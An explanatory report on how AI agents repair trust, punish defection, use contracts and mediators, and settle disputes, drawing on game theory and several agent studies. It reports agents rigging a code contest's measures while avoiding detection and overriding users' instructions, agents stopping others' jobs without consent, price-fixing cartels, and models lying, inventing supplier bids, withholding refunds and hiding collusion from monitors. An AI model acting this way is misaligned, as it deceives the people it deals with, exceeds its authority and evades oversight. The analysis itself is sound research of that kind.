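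Some of the failures came from confusion about the game. The options had neutral names, Option A for defection and Option B for cooperation. After mutual cooperation, one Claude agent wrote "Let's try cooperating with mutual OptionA next round", and both agents then defected. Another recommended Option A, gave up 2 points as a gesture of goodwill and defected. Mistral agents that had been exploited proposed mutual Option A in all 30 cases and then chose it. The researchers can't tell whether such messages were strategic or mistaken. A repair protocol could avoid this ambiguity by requiring agents to name a concrete action, such as "deliver the file by noon tomorrow", instead of promising to cooperate.

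The study does not address the distinction between error and exploitation. The prompts described each agent's moves as its own choices and did not mention possible accidents, so no agent had an honest error to explain. Each record also ended after one further move, and the payments did not affect what the agents would later receive. Copies of one model may respond to apologies differently from agents built on different models. A stronger test would assign apologies and payments at random, mix different models, randomly flip some moves to simulate accidents, and continue for many rounds.

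### Changing the practice and testing the change

If the supplier's agent keeps using the expired key, it will soon fail and have to apologise again. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews experiments on people's trust in robots, reports that apologies, explanations and promises restore less trust as failures accumulate. A broken promise also reduced trust more than simpler attempts at repair did. The supplier's agent would probably break a promise never to miss another delivery, so it should instead promise something it controls and the buyer can check, such as renewing keys a week early.

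The trial period shows whether the change worked. Suppose 30% of deliveries failed with the faulty key system, and 10% would still fail for ordinary reasons after a repair. Requiring nine perfect deliveries would pass only 4% of unrepaired agents, but it would also pass only 39% of repaired ones. A trial of twenty deliveries that allows up to three failures does better, passing 87% of repaired agents and 11% of unrepaired ones. If the supplier keeps paying compensation during the trial, the buyer can afford to run it for that long.

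Small jobs limit the damage if the trial goes badly, but an exploiter can behave well on them and wait for a large one. Raising the job size gradually helps. As long as each job is at least as large as the one before, a patient agent has more to lose on the next job than it can gain by defecting on the current one, even if its partner would retaliate only once. This protection ends at the last large job, so the buyer should ask for a deposit on that job.

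Trust can recover even after a long betrayal. *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026) simulated agents that could choose whom to deal with. One partner behaved well for 80 rounds, betrayed them for 40 and then returned to its earlier behaviour. The agents chose this partner in 53% to 68% of the later rounds, depending on how cautious they were and how fast they learned. In the runs where they went back to it, they took between 3.5 and 14.5 rounds on average, and payoffs recovered to roughly their earlier level. These agents were simple learners, and language-model agents may be slower or quicker to return.

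The protocol should specify when the trial ends. Otherwise the supplier's agent may believe the matter is closed while the buyer's agent still checks every file and treats the next small delay as a breach of the trial's terms. The buyer's agent can keep the failure in its records, marked as repaired, and demand a longer trial if the same cause recurs.

Repair is sometimes not worthwhile. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* describes a protocol in which an agent can close a commitment that its partner has violated and give the work to another agent. For a routine file with many possible suppliers, switching may take less effort than supervising twenty deliveries. But a new supplier has no record with the buyer and may have undiscovered faults, so the buyer's agent would need a trial period for it too.

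## How can agents punish and settle disputes without escalating them?

A repair protocol works only if the agent at fault follows it. If the supplier's agent refuses to pay for the missing sales file and keeps missing deliveries, the buyer's agent needs another way to make defection unprofitable. It can punish the supplier's agent directly, or both agents can hand the dispute to someone else. Punishment has to last long enough to deter an exploiter, but if it lasts too long, it can do more damage than the original failure.

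### The shortest punishment that works

Suppose two agents agree that after any defection they will both defect for k rounds and then return to cooperation. A defector gains T − R immediately and loses R − P in each of the next k rounds. If it discounts later rounds by δ, defecting doesn't pay as long as

(R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ T − R.

With the standard payoffs, T − R and R − P are both 2, so the discounted sum must be at least 1. At δ = 0.9, one round of punishment gives 0.9, which is just too little, while two rounds give 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which is enough.

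Less patient agents need a longer punishment. At δ = 0.6 it takes three rounds, and below δ = 1/2 even permanent retaliation fails. Deterring defection on larger jobs also takes longer. At δ = 0.9, it takes four rounds for a job three times the usual size and 21 rounds for one eight times the usual size. Beyond nine times, no length is enough, because the sum can't exceed 9. The agents then need a deposit or a contract.

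Extra rounds give some safety margin if a partner is less patient than it seems, but the pair loses another 4 points for each extra round after every accident.

### When the alarm is wrong

So far, both agents could see every defection. Now suppose they run a data service together and can't observe each other's work. They see only a monitor, which raises an alarm in a share b of the rounds in which one agent defects and a share a of the rounds in which both cooperate. Both agents see the same alarm, so their records agree, but they can't tell from it who was at fault. They respond to every alarm with k rounds of mutual defection.

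Call the discounted sum D. Without false alarms, cooperation is worth 2 points per round more than mutual defection. With them, the agents spend part of their time in punishment, and the advantage shrinks to 2/(1 + aD). Defecting raises the chance of an alarm only by b − a, since a cooperating agent may trigger one too. Defection therefore doesn't pay if

(b − a) × D × 2/(1 + aD) ≥ 2, which simplifies to (b − 2a) × D ≥ 1.

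The table assumes that the monitor catches half of all defections and that δ is 0.9. No agent defects on purpose outside the agreed punishments.

| False alarms, per cooperative round | Shortest punishment that deters | Each agent's long-run average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 rounds | 3.00 |
| 5% | 4 rounds | 2.67 |
| 10% | 5 rounds | 2.33 |
| 15% | 8 rounds | 1.91 |
| 20% | None is long enough | 1.00 |

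At a false alarm rate of 15%, two honest agents spend more than half their time punishing each other. Better evidence helps more than harsher punishment here. If signed logs cut the rate to 5%, the agents could halve the punishment and would each earn about 40% more.

### Punishing when nobody cheated

In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled this problem using firms that have agreed to limit their output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what its rivals produce. A low price may mean that a rival has secretly overproduced or that demand is weak. Whenever the price falls below a set level, the firms return to competitive output for a fixed time, then limit output again.

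As long as the firms follow this rule, none of them gains by overproducing, so nobody cheats. Every price war in the model therefore follows a spell of weak demand. The firms can work this out, but they still have to carry out the price wars, because excusing low prices would give every firm a reason to cheat.

An agent may still have to punish a partner it correctly infers is innocent, but only if that inference rests on the partner's incentives. If the partner can produce a log of a failed upload that a cheat couldn't have forged, the agents can excuse that failure without weakening the threat of punishment.

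The threat is also weak because both agents would rather not carry it out. Once an alarm has started a punishment, each faces several rounds at 1 point when they could have 3. Agents that can exchange messages can easily agree to skip the punishment this once. But if both expect such an agreement every time, alarms have no consequences, and each once again gains by defecting.

When the agents know who defected, they can solve this with a punishment that benefits the victim. As in contrite tit-for-tat, the defector cooperates for one round while the victim defects. The victim earns 5 points instead of 3 in that round, so it has no reason to waive the punishment. This deters defection if 3δ ≥ 2, and compensating the victim with 3 points in the next round works under the same condition. Neither method works if the alarm doesn't identify the defector. In that case the agents need to bind themselves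 beforehand, for example by letting software that neither can override decide whether to punish.

### Starting with a small penalty

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the successful ones tended to use graduated sanctions. A first offence might bring a small fine, and penalties were larger for more serious or repeated offences. The offender learns from a small fine that someone noticed, and the others can see that they aren't the only ones keeping the rules. The communities also had quick and cheap ways to settle disputes locally.

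Graduated penalties suit agents that can't tell error from exploitation, because honest agents seldom reach the higher ones. Suppose an honest agent fails in 10% of jobs and an exploiter fails in 30%. A flat rule imposes 2 penalty points for every failure. A graduated rule imposes none for the first failure in a block of ten jobs, 2 for the second, 4 for the third and 8 for each later one.

| Average charge per ten jobs | Honest agent | Exploiter |
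|---|---|---|
| Flat rule | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Graduated rule | 0.9 | 8.7 |

The exploiter's extra defections earn it 4 points per ten jobs. The flat rule only takes back this gain, while the graduated rule makes exploitation a clear loss and takes less than half as many points from the honest agent as the flat rule does.

However, an exploiter that knows the graduated rule can use up its free failure on purpose. If it has had no accidents in the first nine jobs, which happens in 39% of blocks, it can defect on the tenth without penalty. The agents can prevent this by requiring compensation from the first failure and applying the rising scale of penalties in addition. They also need lasting identities, since an agent that changes its name starts again at the bottom of the scale.

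### Contracts and mediators

Agents can also change the payoffs before they play. Suppose they sign a contract under which an agent that defects on a cooperator must pay it 3 points. Each agent's payoffs are then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Agent defects | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does, even if the two never meet again. Any payment above 2 points is enough, as with compensation in a repair protocol. But here the defector has already committed to the payment, so it doesn't depend on whether the defector wants to keep the relationship.

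A mediator achieves something similar without payments. It is a third party that can choose moves for the agents, following a plan they all know in advance. If both agents delegate to it, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects on that agent's behalf. When the partner delegates, an agent earns 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by choosing its own move. When the partner doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. Delegating therefore never earns an agent less than defecting.

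Contracts also reduce the damage from false alarms, because a payment moves points from one agent to the other, whereas mutual defection destroys them. Suppose an alarm flags a defector half the time and wrongly flags a given cooperator in 15% of rounds. A payment of 2/(0.5 − 0.15), or about 5.7 points, is enough to deter defection. Two honest agents will pay each other equally often, so over time they still average 3 points, compared with 1.91 when they punish alarms with mutual defection. But the alarm has to identify a specific agent, and an agent that can trigger a false alarm against its partner will profit from it.

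### How language models used them

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation in a prisoner's dilemma, a traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. Each had instructions to maximise its own points. The study ran every combination of players three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

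Under repetition, the same agents played together with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and they saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents met new partners each round and saw each partner's recent history. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved with others, and so on. For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed one, and the agents voted for all the proposals they approved of. They could still refuse to sign the winning contract or delegate to the winning mediator.

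The scores below run from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models with higher scores became more common, but they couldn't do this for reputation.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After higher-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | |
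| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

(The margins of error for repetition and mediators overlap, so their order is uncertain.)

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can sustain full cooperation among selfish agents if the relationship is likely enough to continue, although their strongest result for reputation needs the fuller version. Universal defection also remains stable under all four, so the differences can't come from what the arrangements make possible. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that agents find some arrangements easier to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the game to the question of whether to delegate. To use a reputation, an agent has to interpret a history and guess what it predicts.

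The models did this badly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. They also mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions in 58% of their reasoning under the reputation arrangement, far more than under the others.

The vote also helped contracts and mediators, because a group needs only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. When a contract won the vote, all players signed it at an even higher rate. Mediators did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. When those models became rare in the simulated population, mediators did as well as contracts.

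An agent can evidently lose out under a contract it has freely signed. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if every agent had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in these games.

In the comparison, the software also made every payment and carried out every mediator's plan, so no agent could sign a contract and then refuse to pay. Such enforcement is hard to get outside a simulation, where agents would need someone to verify what each of them did, hold the money and resist pressure from either side. Anthropic notes that agents currently have no court to appeal to. Repetition needs no enforcer, so its score of 0.59 is more impressive than its place in the table suggests. The games also had no accidental defections, so they don't show whether models would write contracts that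 treat honest mistakes fairly.

### Fixes for agents that serve different users

In many shared workspaces, the most useful outside help may have nothing to do with punishment. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving a different simulated user, with a single agent that served everyone. The agents in a team had to share something and could message each other. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings. In the first two, the figures are shares of the best achievable outcome. For the clinic, they show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way got a new one.

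| Shared resource | Separate agents | One agent for everyone | Separate agents with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for computing jobs | 30% | 64% | Better than one agent for everyone in groups of 4 and 8, but not 16 |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | 95% |

The researchers fixed the computing budget problem by adding an agent to lead the team and telling it to get the most value from the budget. Without a lead, many agents in the larger teams never did anything. For the merge queue, the researchers told the agents the release manager's order of priority, and a lead announced early which change would have to wait. Opus 5 agents did about as well without the lead once they knew the order. The clinic's agents got firmer booking rules, such as never sending an urgent patient elsewhere and acting on information from a relative's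 call.

The fourth setting shows how easily an agent could mistake a coordination failure for exploitation. Groups of users ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent responsible for placing the order or booking. But the request had entered that agent's context before it acted in only 47% to 67% of those runs. When the request was missed, it would look to the user's agent as if its partner had received the request and ignored it.

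Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with a block that stopped an agent from checking out while it had unread messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of unchanged reruns. Letting only a team lead check out made almost no difference (47%). Written rules against overriding others and checking out early helped Claude teams, but agents still overrode requests. A platform can therefore do more by making a mistake impossible than by forbidding it, and it doesn't have to establish anyone's intent.

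Someone has to own the platform, though, and decide what counts as a good outcome. Paliskara and colleagues note that a team lead isn't always available in systems that arise on their own. In the budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without those agents' agreement about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group's total can rise even when some of its users lose work they never agreed to give up.

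### Whose consent does a settlement need?

The performance contest between Mythos 5 agents in the code-migration experiment raises the same question. In one run, the agent working in Rust expected its version to win and described the idea of a contest as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that the other agents would accept as neutral but that would probably favour Rust, and warned itself not to get caught choosing them for that reason. Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript gave up the codebase without resistance.

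This worked well for ending the conflict because it replaced sabotage with a test that anyone could check, and the losers kept their word. But nobody had asked for the fastest backend. Two of the three agents gave up the one thing their instructions required, without the authority to do so. When agents instead called a truce, explained the conflict and asked for a human, they left that choice to the human.

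An agent can reasonably settle matters its user has left to it, such as who repairs a file or which job runs first. A settlement that changes what a user asked for needs that user's consent, and if it changes a shared system, it also needs the owner's consent. If three users each want the same backend in a different language, they can't all get what they want. The users or the owner should decide whose request to turn down, or at least agree beforehand to let a contest decide.

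Asking people about everything would be slow, and they would soon stop reading the requests, so users could set limits in advance. The buyer in the earlier example might let its agent accept up to $300 in compensation and a day's delay, but require it to ask before it cancels the contract. Agents should also refer anything irreversible, and any conflict between two users' instructions, to a person.

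If the Rust version stays in place while the agents wait for an answer, the agent that installed it gains from every delay. The agents could instead restore the original Python backend, which favours none of them, and send a joint message setting out each agent's instructions and actions. When the users belong to different companies, there may be no one with authority over them all. They would then have to negotiate among themselves unless a contract named an arbitrator.

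### The same tools can protect a cartel

The main objection to all these arrangements is that they protect any cooperation that benefits the agents involved, even if it harms everyone else. Green and Porter's firms were a cartel, and the proof in *CoopEval* covers any outcome that all the players prefer, whatever it does to people outside the game. With the standard payoffs, two agents together gain 4 points per round by cooperating instead of defecting. If their cooperation takes more than 4 points per round from their customers, a lasting feud between the agents would be better overall.

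Anthropic tested this with three to eight agents that sold the same product. Each bought it at a wholesale price of 10 and was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

In theory, the threat of punishment can sustain such a deal. If n sellers share the profit equally, one that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one round, and a price war then leaves nothing for anyone. Undercutting doesn't pay if δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The threshold is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight, so at δ = 0.9 even the largest of Anthropic's groups could sustain a cartel.

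Closing the private channel didn't stop the collusion. The agents used a public price board to match one another's prices to the penny. Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, since competition also pushes sellers with equal costs towards one price. Judging collusion requires knowing how far that price stays above cost. Still, a public price board lets each seller see immediately when another undercuts it, which a cartel needs in order to punish cheating.

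A market operator could make collusion harder by hiding sellers' prices from one another or delaying their release. The sellers would then react to more false alarms, and if these were frequent enough, no punishment would hold the cartel together. But the same uncertainty would also break up honest cooperation, and customers still need to see prices.

Contracts and mediators are easier to police than repeated interaction because they depend on an enforcer. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements between companies, and a platform could refuse to collect payments under a contract that sets minimum prices. It could also inspect a mediator's plan before agents use it. When agents sustain a deal through repeated interaction, they enforce it themselves, so the platform has no similar opportunity to intervene. Tewolde recommends that tests of these arrangements ask who benefits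 and who is harmed, rather than assume that more cooperation is safer in itself. The question of consent also applies to people outside the deal, who have not agreed to it.

### When agents learn not to be exploited

Training agents that others can't exploit might reduce the need for punishment and contracts, but it may also lead those agents to exploit others. Anderson reports that after Anthropic tried this, Claude lied, withheld refunds, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena. Anthropic blamed both this training and the business-specific training, and according to Anderson the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out for Claude Opus 4.8. That model then did worse than Opus 4.7 at running the simulated business, partly because, according to its system card, it was poor at resisting adversarial agents.

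Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, reports in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that Opus 4.8 formed price-fixing cartels in 4 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, so "disappeared" is too strong if it means that Opus 4.8 no longer colludes. Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12. In the arena itself, Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices, so Anderson may be right about that setting. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it dealt with the other agents much more.

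The simulation also gave agents strong reasons to behave badly. The prompt for Claude Mythos Preview threatened to shut down less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, an online digest of that model's system card. A cartel raises profits, so a model could form one under such a prompt even without training against exploitation. To separate the causes, Anthropic would have to build otherwise identical models with and without each kind of training and test them under several prompts. Comparing Opus 4.8 with earlier models can't separate the causes, because the models differ in other ways too.

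If the training was partly responsible, it affects more than cartels. Anderson warns that pressure to resist other agents may entrench a model's current goal and make the model harder for people to correct. Such an agent might also reject a fair settlement because it treats every proposal from a rival as attempted manipulation. Anderson also thinks that penalising collusion whenever a monitor catches it may not help, because a model that still earns more by colluding could learn to hide it.

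In later models, collusion and exploitation don't always go together. Claude Opus 5 made a record profit in the simulation, but it also broke truces and invented bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion by any of those three models, which met in four arena games, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.
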